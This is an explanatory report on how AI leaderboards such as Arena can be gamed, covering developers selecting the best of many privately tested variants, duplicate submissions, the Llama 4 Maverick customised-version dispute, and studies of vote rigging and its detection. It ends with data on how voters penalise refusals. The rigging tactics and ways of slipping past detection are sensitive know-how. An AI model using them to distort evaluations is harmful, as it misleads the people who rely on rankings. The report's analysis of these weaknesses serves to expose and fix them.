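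Raschka (2026) warns that differences between scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as changes in the models. His online gallery of AI models keeps the old and new scores separate, but in early November only 15 of its 110 entries had a total for version 5.0. Artificial Analysis could score the same models on both versions for a few months to show how many pairs of models change order. It could also announce new tests before seeing how the latest models do on them. Version 4.2 appeared the day after the company published its results for GPT-6 Astra. The company said it had been planning the changes for months, but anyone who chooses tests after seeing results can influence which model comes first, even without meaning to.

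### What a larger arena would cure

More votes reduce sampling error. If Gemini 4 Carbon really is 4 points better than Argon, enough votes would establish its lead, and erasing that lead would require reversing 0.6% of Carbon's votes, however many votes it had. But if the two models are equally good, their order will keep changing by chance, and the share of votes needed to reverse it will shrink as the total grows.

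When the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes poorly, as in the earlier example with five voters, adding models can change the order however many votes are collected. Fleisig and colleagues looked for this lasting effect by repeating their experiment with 25% to 200% of the original votes. The gains from adding copies rose slightly as the number of votes grew. The samples larger than the original reused existing votes, so they also repeated any chance effects in them. The smaller samples are better evidence, because gains caused mostly by chance should have shrunk as the sample grew towards its full size.

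A larger pool of models protects a ranking against copies more than additional votes do. Ten copies would make up 15% of a pool that started with 55 models, but about 2% of Arena's chat ranking, which covers 427. Specialised arenas with fewer models are more exposed. But a larger pool also gives a manipulator more models to choose from, and the top models' scores may be so close that a small shift reorders them.

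An operator can check whether including the third model has a lasting effect on the gap between A and B by resampling the votes many times and fitting the scores to each sample twice, once with the third model and once without it. If including the third model shifts the gap in the same direction in nearly every sample, sampling error is an unlikely explanation, and collecting more votes will not remove the effect.

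## What developers gain from private testing and duplicate submissions

Developers have little say over which rival models appear on an arena, but they can enter several versions of their own. Luck affects every arena score, so the highest of several scores usually overstates how good the model is. A developer can test variants in private and publish only the one that scores highest, or list near-identical models publicly and advertise whichever ranks highest.

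### The best of several noisy scores

If a developer tests N equally good variants, the highest score will on average be too high by

overstatement = c(N) × σ

Here σ is the standard error of each score, and c(N) rises slowly with the number of variants. The table assumes the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Variants tested | c(N) | Overstatement if σ is 5 points | Overstatement if σ is 10 points |
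|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 | 19 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

In Arena's November 2026 table, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes and a margin of ±10 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to rank a model, the standard error would be about 10. If a developer tested 50 equally strong variants with 1,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average, which is as large as the gap between first and fifth place in that table.

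Variants usually differ in quality, and then part of the gain is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the winner's average lead over a typical variant splits into two parts:

real gain = c(N) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

luck = c(N) × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With ten variants, a τ of 10 and a σ of 5, the winner scores about 17 points above the average variant, of which about 14 are real and 3 are luck. Luck adds less than the 8 points it adds with identical variants because real differences between the variants now mostly determine which one wins.

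New votes dilute this luck only gradually if the old votes stay in the average. Suppose a variant wins a private test with a score that is 8 points too high after 4,000 votes. If the arena keeps those votes, another 4,000 will cut the average overstatement to 4 points, and another 12,000 would cut it to 2. If the arena discards them and starts again when the model comes out, the overstatement disappears, but the new score will be noisy until enough votes arrive.

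### An audit of private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of letting a few large developers exploit this kind of selection. They combined records of 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting few battles.

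Arena does not publish who owns the unreleased models on its site. To find out, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. By this count, Meta had 27 private variants on the main arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the arena for questions about images. Google had ten on the main arena. The counts are approximate because models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong, and Meta's total may be unusually high because the study covered the run-up to a major release.

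Meta's potential gain depends on how different the variants were. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, picking the best would have added about 10 points by luck.

Singh and colleagues originally published a much larger estimate of the possible gain, about 100 points. Arena's team objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of simulating battles, so its result depended on how wide the researchers had made the curve. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulated battles and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to them. The best of 20 variants then came out about 50 points ahead, though one summary in the paper still gives 100 points for ten variants.

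LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the figure in the table for a standard error of 5. LMArena simulated identical models, whereas Singh and colleagues simulated variants of different quality. For the best of 20 variants to lead by 50 points, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 27. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, only about 7 of the 50 points are luck, and the other 43 come from choosing a better variant.

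*Feedback on Figure 7* argues that such real gains are no problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This reasonably defends the score's accuracy but is less convincing as a defence of the contest's fairness, since a developer that can compare 27 variants on Arena has an advantage over an equally capable one that must choose without Arena's votes. The chosen variant may also suit Arena's voters better than other users.

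LMArena also argued that the bias from luck quickly goes to zero as new votes arrive. This is correct for a model that stays on the site, but the first published score can still be biased, and that is the score a developer is likely to advertise at launch. LMArena acknowledged that it had counted votes from the start of private testing towards the 2,000 it wanted before announcing a model's score. A model could therefore enter the ranking with a score based on the same votes that had made it the winner of a private test.

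### Two identical copies

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tested the strategy on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so there was no evidence that the copies performed differently. The margins were about 20 points on each side, and with that much noise, two identical models will end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore did not reveal a fault in the scoring. But developers can still exploit the noise when the intervals overlap, because a developer that published only the copy with 1069 would have moved up four places without improving its model.

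The researchers also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version, although Cohere had considered both good enough to release.

### Who could test

According to Singh and colleagues, Arena had an unstated policy of letting selected developers test many variants and withdraw the weaker ones. They found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. They also noted that in November 2024 an OpenAI model took first place from Google, and a new Google model took it back the next day. This seemed unlikely unless Google had been testing several models at once.

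LMArena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It said that larger laboratories submitted more variants because they built more models, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

The policy from that period supports part of each account. LMSYS (2024) openly described anonymous tests of unreleased models, with results that went only to the developer, and allowed developers to withdraw a model. The May 2024 version does not say that a developer may test several variants at the same time, so a laboratory that read it would not have learned that it could enter 27 variants. LMArena promised in its reply to make this permission explicit, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* did so later in 2025.

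Private testing was already common when LMArena reported, around its second anniversary, that its users had evaluated more than 400 public models and taken part in more than 300 tests of unreleased ones.

### Votes and prompts as training material

A company that serves its own model sees every prompt an arena sends it and can use those prompts for training. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of these prompts from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%.

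Some of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Extra variants also brought in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three.

LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles. The figures differed mostly because the lower one covered only models whose makers had published more than the weights, which excluded families such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's revised shares for both groups of open models total 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena acknowledged showing the best models more often, whichever company had built them, and said it did so to give users a better experience.

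To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each copy got the same amount of training, but Arena supplied 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
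| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, which against this one opponent is equivalent to about 200 points on Arena's scale. That is far more than a developer could gain by picking the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants.

LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not show what would happen on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate closely with Arena's. But that correlation was measured across ordinary models and could be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena's prompts.

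The experiment also compared using Arena data with using none. Every developer could already use the votes and prompts that Arena had released publicly, so the advantage of private access comes from the additional data, and the experiment did not isolate the value of that data. It may still be valuable because it is recent. 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

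Singh and colleagues interpreted the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the models had overfitted to Arena. The scores do show that the training didn't improve exam knowledge. But MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, while Arena's prompts are real user requests, so a model could become a better chat assistant without scoring higher on MMLU. A fairer test would have used human judges and new requests from people who don't use Arena.

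### Models that quietly disappeared

Arena cannot keep every old model in its battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, without any announcement, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share was somewhat higher for open-weight models (87.8%) and fully open-source models (89%) than for proprietary models (80%).

Retiring a model can distort a ranking if users' requests change afterwards. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a strong multilingual model that was retired early would have missed the prompts that suited it best. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the second kind gradually replaced most of the first. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

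That simulation shows what could happen but gives little idea of how much this has affected Arena. One of its models beat another 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second, a much bigger reversal than most real models would show. A second simulation showed that rankings also become unreliable when retirements leave groups of models with few or no shared opponents.

In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the count of retired models and promised to mark them clearly. It has kept a public list of them since June 2025.

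### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

While Singh and colleagues were finishing their study, a public dispute showed how far a tested model could differ from the one released to the public. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the company's head of generative AI wrote, in a post quoted by Willison, that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this score put that version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

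The version that developers could download differed from the experimental version that was ranked. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, said it would add the downloadable version to the site, and announced changes to its rules. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the experimental version's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons.

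Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post showing the downloadable version in 32nd place after LMArena added it. Luck is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 places. Voters had liked a different version that most people could not use, and more votes for that version would only have confirmed their preference.

Meta had partly disclosed the customisation. Its launch material described the ranked version as "optimized for conversationality", and the name on Arena included the word "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But the policy LMSYS had published a year earlier limited the leaderboard to models that other people could access. Unless Meta offered the experimental version somewhere else, Arena seems to have broken its own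 rule by ranking it.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has adopted the ones about disclosure more fully than those that would restrict developers.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena sends the results of private tests only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants, within the limits of Arena's system |
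| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty, without favouring large developers | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
| Disclose all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The rules now address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score published at launch for a model available only on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must release it within two weeks. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs. Developers must also keep a ranked model available to Arena for at least 30 days, up from two weeks previously.

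Arena's "preliminary" label differs from what LMArena had promised. LMArena planned to label a score only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's rule covers every model first tested anonymously, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number. The label warns readers about the selection effect but does not remove it, which Arena could do by leaving the test votes out of the public score. Arena can restrict a score to later votes. It did so for Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards in July 2026, though it gave no reason.

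Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete, but tests of public models must run to the end. Arena also lets unreleased models appear in up to 80% of battles. It shares conversations from these tests with the developers, and the former limit of 20% of the votes is no longer in its policy. Some of these developers also pay Arena for analyses.

In mid-2025 LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard, but under its current policy it promises only a portion of its data, so outsiders may have lost some access. If Arena also published how many variants each developer had tested, readers could estimate the likely overstatement without learning anything about the rejected models.

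### Why public copies pay

A ban on private testing would not remove the advantage of submitting a model several times. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, by Chris Hays and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies developers who openly enter copies of a model and keep all of them on the leaderboard. As shown earlier, copies can change a ranking when voters disagree, but this paper assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, so the only source of error is the limited number of votes.

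Hays and colleagues assumed that developers want to be first on some leaderboard, such as the ranking of all models, of open-weight models or of cheap ones. Submitting an additional copy of a model gives the developer another chance of a lucky score, which the researchers compared to a lottery ticket. It also adds a competitor, which can slightly raise or lower the other models' scores.

The researchers proved that, with enough models and enough votes for each pair, the extra chance of winning from submitting a duplicate outweighs any harm from adding a competitor. This holds for any model with a real chance of winning a leaderboard that matters to its developer, provided the developer is not already certain to win. In the simplest case, ten developers each enter one equally good model, and each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the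 14 models and its chance rises to 36%.

To estimate the effect in practice, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They simulated votes with and without copies, using the average number of votes per pair in each arena. Some models rose seven or more places with a single copy. Further copies also helped, each slightly less than the one before.

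The largest gains were in the rankings for coding, expert prompts and long conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Models in the middle of a group with similar scores gained most. If each score has a standard error of 10, the higher-scoring of two copies will score about 6 points too high on average, enough to pass six models that are a point apart. The best and worst models gained almost nothing, partly because fewer models had scores close to theirs and partly because a model near the top can rise only a few places.

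More votes reduce the advantage from public copies more slowly than they reduce the bias from private testing. If a model's total number of votes quadruples after a private test, three quarters of the votes are new and the overstatement falls by three quarters. With public copies, the developer can keep pointing to whichever copy is ahead, so its advantage shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, and quadrupling the votes halves it.

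These gains are in leaderboard places, and many would fall within the margins of error. But Arena sorts models by score alone, so a copy that scores high by chance can visibly move up even when its rank spread hardly changes. A leaderboard that grouped statistically tied models together would give developers less reason to submit copies.

### Making developers choose first

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which makes each developer rank its own models before seeing the votes. The arena fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual, then lowers some of them:

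corrected score of a model = lowest score among that model and all models its developer ranked above it

Suppose a developer enters two copies and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1510 and copy 2 scores 1520, both end up with 1510. If copy 1 scores 1520 and copy 2 scores 1510, the scores stay as they are. In both cases the developer's best corrected score is copy 1's score, so the second copy gives the developer no extra chance at a higher score. The arena doesn't need to identify copies, which would be difficult when developers keep their models' weights secret.

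The guarantee is approximate. With enough models and enough votes for each pair, a developer that enters each of its distinct models once could gain at most a small amount by doing anything else, whatever rankings the developers submit. A small advantage can remain because an additional competitor still affects the fitted scores. In the simulations, submitting copies brought almost no benefit on average under the new rule, though a few models still rose by about two places.

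The rule can also make the scores more accurate. If developers rank their models correctly, the largest error among the models' scores never increases. In the simulations, the final rankings were closer to the true order than under Arena's method, and they usually stayed closer when developers made some mistakes. The benefit disappeared once the developers' rankings contained about as many wrongly ordered pairs as there were models in the arena.

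But a developer that knows the correct order may have a reason to misreport it. Suppose its closed model has a true score of 1450 and its open-weight model a true score of 1445. The closed model has no chance of leading the overall ranking, but the open one could lead the ranking of open models. If the developer puts the closed model first and that model happens to score only 1430, the open model's score cannot exceed 1430 either. With a standard error of 10 for each model, this cap lowers the open model's score by about 3.5 points on average. Ranking the open model first avoids this risk and hurts only the closed model's position, which the developer doesn't care about.

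One solution is to apply the correction separately within each leaderboard, so that a closed model cannot lower an open model's score in the ranking of open models. Hays and colleagues proved that under this rule, a developer that enters each model once has no reason to lie, however few votes there are. The disadvantage is that two models might appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards, which could confuse readers.

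Another version applies the developer's ranking only where confidence intervals overlap. With enough votes, the arena then finds the correct order even if the developer lied or didn't know which of its models was better. Private testing could help honest developers decide on their rankings, and they wouldn't benefit from lucky test results as long as the arena left the test votes out of the public scores.

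Both versions assume that developers submit all their models and rankings before the voting starts, but on a live arena new models arrive every week. A developer could enter a copy of a model, wait for its score, then enter another copy ranked above the first, and repeat this until a copy scored high by chance. An arena could prevent this by requiring developers to rank new models below their old ones, but then no new model could score higher than its predecessor, even if it was much better.

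## How far voters can rig an arena

Voters can also distort an arena's ranking. They might lie about which answer is better, or vote honestly but only on prompts that suit a favourite model. Researchers have tried both tactics on copies of Arena's past votes.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any voting rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, if at least three candidates could win. Unless the rule lets one voter dictate the result, a voter can sometimes get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

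A majority vote between two candidates is safe from strategic voting, because voting against your favourite can never help it. An arena lacks this protection even though each battle has only two candidates, because the votes from all battles feed into one ranking of hundreds of models. Asking for pairwise votes instead of full rankings does not prevent strategic voting either, since Gibbard's version of the theorem covers ballots of any form.

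Lying may still help a voter only rarely, and it requires a good idea of how everyone else is voting. Arena publishes its scores, so its main protection is hiding the models' names until after the vote. Several research teams have shown that people can often work out the names anyway. A manipulator on an arena also has options that voters in ordinary elections lack, such as casting many votes, choosing the question, and skipping any battle that doesn't help.

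### Helping a model by voting on its rivals

In the five-voter election described earlier, Bradley-Terry puts B above A because B beats C by 5 to 0. Suppose some of the three voters who rank A first falsely vote for C over B.

| False votes | Result of B against C | A's position relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–0 | 53 points behind |
| 1 | 4–1 | Level |
| 2 | 3–2 | 47 points ahead |

A single false vote out of 15 erases B's lead, even though A took no part in that battle. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley-Terry orders models by their average win rates, so A gains on B whenever B loses to anyone. When pairings are uneven, votes that raise C's score can also help A if A has often beaten C, because A's wins then count as wins over a stronger model.

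### Rigging copies of the vote record

Min, Pang and colleagues measured this effect in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). They simulated a manipulator adding votes to about 1.7 million past Arena votes on 129 models. If the manipulator knew the models' names and voted only in battles that included the target, 20,000 new battles raised the target by about 4 places on average. If the manipulator voted in every battle, choosing whichever result helped the target most, the average gain was about 10 places.

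In another test, the target model appeared in none of the new battles, but rigged votes on other models still lifted it from 92nd place to 86th or 87th, depending on the method. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other people reduced the gains by only about one place.

Min and colleagues write that hundreds of new votes can be enough to raise a model's rank. This is plausible for a model just behind its nearest rival, but in the main test the better tactic, voting in every battle, gained an average of one place per 2,000 votes. The other tactic, voting only in battles that include the target model, needs far fewer votes, because a given model appears in only about 310 of 20,000 battles when 129 models are equally likely to be chosen. It therefore suits a manipulator who can cast few votes, while voting in every battle suits one who has access to few battles.

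The researchers also tried a more realistic version, with 25 models, about 23,000 votes and a manipulator who had to guess the models' names. On average, a manipulator with the full voting record gained about 5 places, and one who knew only the public scores gained 3.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's team on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Their simulation used a similar record of 1.67 million votes. The simulated manipulator recognised the target 95% of the time and did not vote the rest of the time.

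| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Battles started |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a top-five model by one place took from 163 to 3,125 votes, depending on the gap to its neighbour and how many votes the models already had. The manipulator had to start about 65 battles for each vote, because the target model rarely appeared.

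Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 dishonest votes to their smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Their most thorough method, which recalculated the scores to choose each vote, raised models by up to 20 places and moved 23 of them by more than ten. A simple rule with no recalculation raised models by up to 15 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. These results assume the manipulator always knows which models are answering.

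Some of the smallest vote counts in this research come from giving the manipulator even more control. In the data that Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied, nine added votes were enough to replace the leader, but the researchers could choose which models met, whereas on a real arena the site chooses. With 64 models there are 2,016 possible pairs, so if the site drew each pair with equal probability, a manipulator who needed nine battles between particular pairs would have to start about 18,000 battles.

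### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A manipulator can favor a model while voting honestly and without knowing the models' names. If the model is unusually good at Hungarian, the manipulator can ask questions only in Hungarian and vote for the better answer. Together, these votes make Hungarian count for more in the ranking.

Fleisig and colleagues tested how far voters can rig an arena by adding up to 10,000 battles in whichever language suited the target model best. Models rose by up to 15 places, as Reka Core did when it went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts. Adding as few as 500 battles had some effect.

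Luck probably inflates these gains. The researchers considered any language with at least 20 battles, and they added copies of existing battles instead of collecting new ones. With 55 models and so few battles, a model's best language may just be one where it happened to win, and copying those battles repeats its luck. The researchers also found that models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles, which fits this explanation.

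They also grouped prompts by whether they called for things like creativity, mathematics or specialist knowledge. Models still rose by up to 14 places. This is probably better evidence, since such broad groups should contain far more battles than a language like Scots, which they also used.

The largest jump, 45 places, came from combining chosen prompts with inserted copies of other models. But only nine models moved more than ten places this way, compared with 23 when the manipulator cast dishonest votes.

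### What it would take on the live site

All of these studies used past data, and none of the researchers tried to change Arena's real ranking. The simulated manipulators therefore never had to get past the site's defences.

Arena's live text ranking also has many more votes than the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used, with over 9 million by late November 2026. When they varied the size of their dataset, a manipulator needed roughly the same share of the votes each time. At that rate, a manipulator who needed 2,000 votes in their dataset would need about 185,000 on the live ranking. About 53,000 ordinary users would cast that many, based on the average of 3.5 votes per user in the records used by Huang, Nasr and colleagues. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are easier to manipulate because some have only about 100,000 votes.

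The total number of votes gives less protection to a new model. As shown earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon had so few votes and such a small lead in Arena's November table that reversing about 25 votes would have erased the lead. A manipulator who could only add votes would have needed about 50, all against Carbon.

### Motives and known cases

Developers have an obvious motive to rig votes, and they can recognise their own models' answers more easily than outsiders can. Outsiders also have a motive, because they can bet on the ranking.

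Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets, offer contracts that pay out according to which model is first on Arena's text leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists monthly trading volumes from both markets. Trading in Polymarket's contracts on the best model fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026, and totaled about $202 million over the 15 months listed. Kalshi's October volume was about $97,000. Volume overstates what a manipulator could win, because the same contract can change hands many times and a large bet moves the price.

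The rules of these contracts make small leads valuable. A 2025 contract described in Struct's *which company has best ai model end of 2025*, which attracted 12,396 traders, paid out if a Google model had the highest score at noon on 31 December, however small its lead. A manipulator would need to keep a model in first place only until the ranking was checked, and a later correction by Arena might come too late to affect the payout.

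Polymarket's contracts are bets on a company, while Kalshi's are bets on a single model. In late November, Google held the top three places on the leaderboard, according to DeFi Rate, so voters could not have made Google lose just by pushing down its best model. A contract on one model is easier to rig, but so little money was traded on Kalshi that there was less to gain from doing so.

No case of vote rigging on Arena has been publicly confirmed. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts. An anonymous person has since claimed online to have rigged votes and won money betting on the result, but Arena's team disputed that such an attack would get past its filters. The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because careful manipulators are hard to detect.

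### Making an attack expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = (N / m) × price of an account + N × price of an action + preparation

Here N is the number of actions, such as starting a battle or voting, and m is the number the site allows per account. Without defences, one account would be enough and each action would cost almost nothing. The remaining cost would be preparation, mainly learning to recognise the models, which the researchers put at $440 in total. A real attack would have cost more, because Arena already had bot detection, activity limits and checks for malicious users. By January 2025 it was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

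Login requirements and limits on battles per account work best together. If an account could start only 100 battles, the 45,000 needed to move a model from second place to first would require 450 accounts. A manipulator would need fewer if the limit reset every day and they spread the battles over several days. Arena now offers free accounts, but accounts that require only an email address are easy to create. Requiring a phone number would make it harder to create many accounts. Honest users already have a phone number, but some might refuse to share it, and others might ask different questions once they were no longer anonymous.

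Manipulators can pay services to solve CAPTCHAs, so CAPTCHAs add a small cost to every action, but they also annoy honest users. A site could instead ignore votes on repeated prompts or give them less weight. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that preparing each new prompt would cost a manipulator up to about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. This is probably too high, because Min and colleagues could still recognise models on prompts they had not prepared for. Ignoring votes on repeated prompts would also discard votes from honest people who ask the same question.

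### Spotting dishonest voters

Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for people whose votes always help the same model. Honest votes on other models should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. If helping and hurting were equally likely, the chance that 20 honest votes would all help it would be about one in a million.

A careful manipulator would be less consistent. If 60% of a person's votes helped the target instead of the expected 50%, it would take about 225 votes for the difference to reach three standard errors. With hundreds of models to check, some honest voters would reach that threshold by chance, so the site would need a stricter test. Since the average user casts only 3.5 votes, a manipulator could also spread the votes over many accounts, each with too few votes to judge.

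Skipped battles are easier to notice, because someone who votes only when the target model appears might start 65 battles for every vote. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that arenas stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting. But forcing honest users to vote would produce careless votes, and a manipulator could respond by voting in every battle, which Min and colleagues found to be more effective anyway.

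Arenas can also compare each person's votes with what the public scores predict. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculated how likely an honest user would be to produce a given set of votes and flagged the least likely 1%. This caught manipulators who voted at random in battles without the target model, but not those who followed the public ranking instead. In a similar test by Min and colleagues, a manipulator who made about 20% of their votes ordinary ones cut the detection rate to 20% while losing less than 15% of the gain in rank.

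Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores to catch manipulators who copy the public ranking when they vote. The manipulators' votes would repeat the errors in those scores, which the site could recognise. Larger alterations make detection easier but make the public ranking less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a leaderboard.

Any test that flags voters for unusual voting patterns can also flag honest people. A 1% threshold would have flagged nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the researchers' data even if all of them were honest. People with unusual tastes would be flagged more often than people who agreed with the majority, so removing flagged votes would underrepresent minority preferences, which is a problem if the leaderboard is treated as an election.

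Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for models that were unlikely to win, judging by their scores. When they discarded every vote in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning had lost, the manipulator still gained 6 or 7 places, compared with 9 or 10 under a much looser filter. The strict filter would also badly distort honest results, because a model that beat another 75% of the time would appear to beat it every time.

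### Giving groups of prompts equal weight

None of these checks can reliably catch someone who votes honestly on chosen prompts. Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups, for example by language, and giving each group the same total weight. Ten thousand extra Hungarian battles would then make the Hungarian results more precise without giving Hungarian more weight.

However, equal weights could make small groups easier to rig. If an arena had 90,000 English votes and 100 Hungarian ones, each Hungarian vote would count as much as 900 English votes, so a few dozen dishonest Hungarian votes could change the overall ranking. An arena could instead fix each group's weight by how many people need that kind of help, and leave out groups with too few votes. A manipulator could still choose prompts within a group that favoured a model, such as mathematics questions in Hungarian.

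Fleisig and colleagues also outline a version of Bradley-Terry that doesn't need fixed groups. It measures how similar the prompts and answers in different battles are, and is meant to make each additional battle of the same kind count for less. They have not yet tested it on real votes, and they acknowledge that measuring all the similarities could take a lot of computation.

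## What leaderboards do to the evaluation of AI safety

Honest voters can also make a ranking a less reliable guide to safety, because people rarely prefer a response that refuses their request. Models ought to refuse some requests, so a ranking based on preferences may place a model that refuses them below one that complies.

### How refusals fare in Arena votes

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured this effect on nearly 50,000 Arena battles, using a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers. An ethical refusal cites harm, the law or morality, while a technical refusal cites a limit of the system, such as having no access to live news. A disclaimer raises a similar concern but still answers, at least in part. A follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), had AI judges evaluate the same battles.

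| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won with GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 46% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 46% |
| Technical disclaimer | 6% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 3% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 31% |

Ethical refusals won only 8% of their battles. Answers that included an ethical disclaimer won about as often as standard answers. After adjusting for factors such as answer length and whether the opponent also refused, Pasch found a penalty of 32 percentage points for ethical refusals, 20 for technical refusals and 6 for ethical disclaimers.

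Refusals are rare, so their effect on a model's overall score is smaller than these figures suggest. If a tie counts as half a win, an ethical refusal scores about 28% and a standard answer about 51%. A model that refused 5% of the prompts that an otherwise equal model answered would lose just over one percentage point of its win rate, or about 8 points on Arena's scale. That is still twice the gap between first and second place in Arena's November table.

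This estimate assumes that the refusals cause the losses. Prompts that lead to refusals differ from other prompts, and voters might behave differently on them even without a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to isolating the effect of refusals by using logs of ordinary chats. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in the two cases. Of 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal, and the other six showed no clear effect. This suggests that many users dislike refusals, but how strongly they react varies with the model and its users.

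Whether the penalty is bad for safety depends on which requests the models refused. If a model refuses a harmless question, voters are right to mark it down. Pasch's first study found that voters were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. The win rates in the table combine warranted and needless refusals, so they measure the penalty for refusing in general rather than for being safe.

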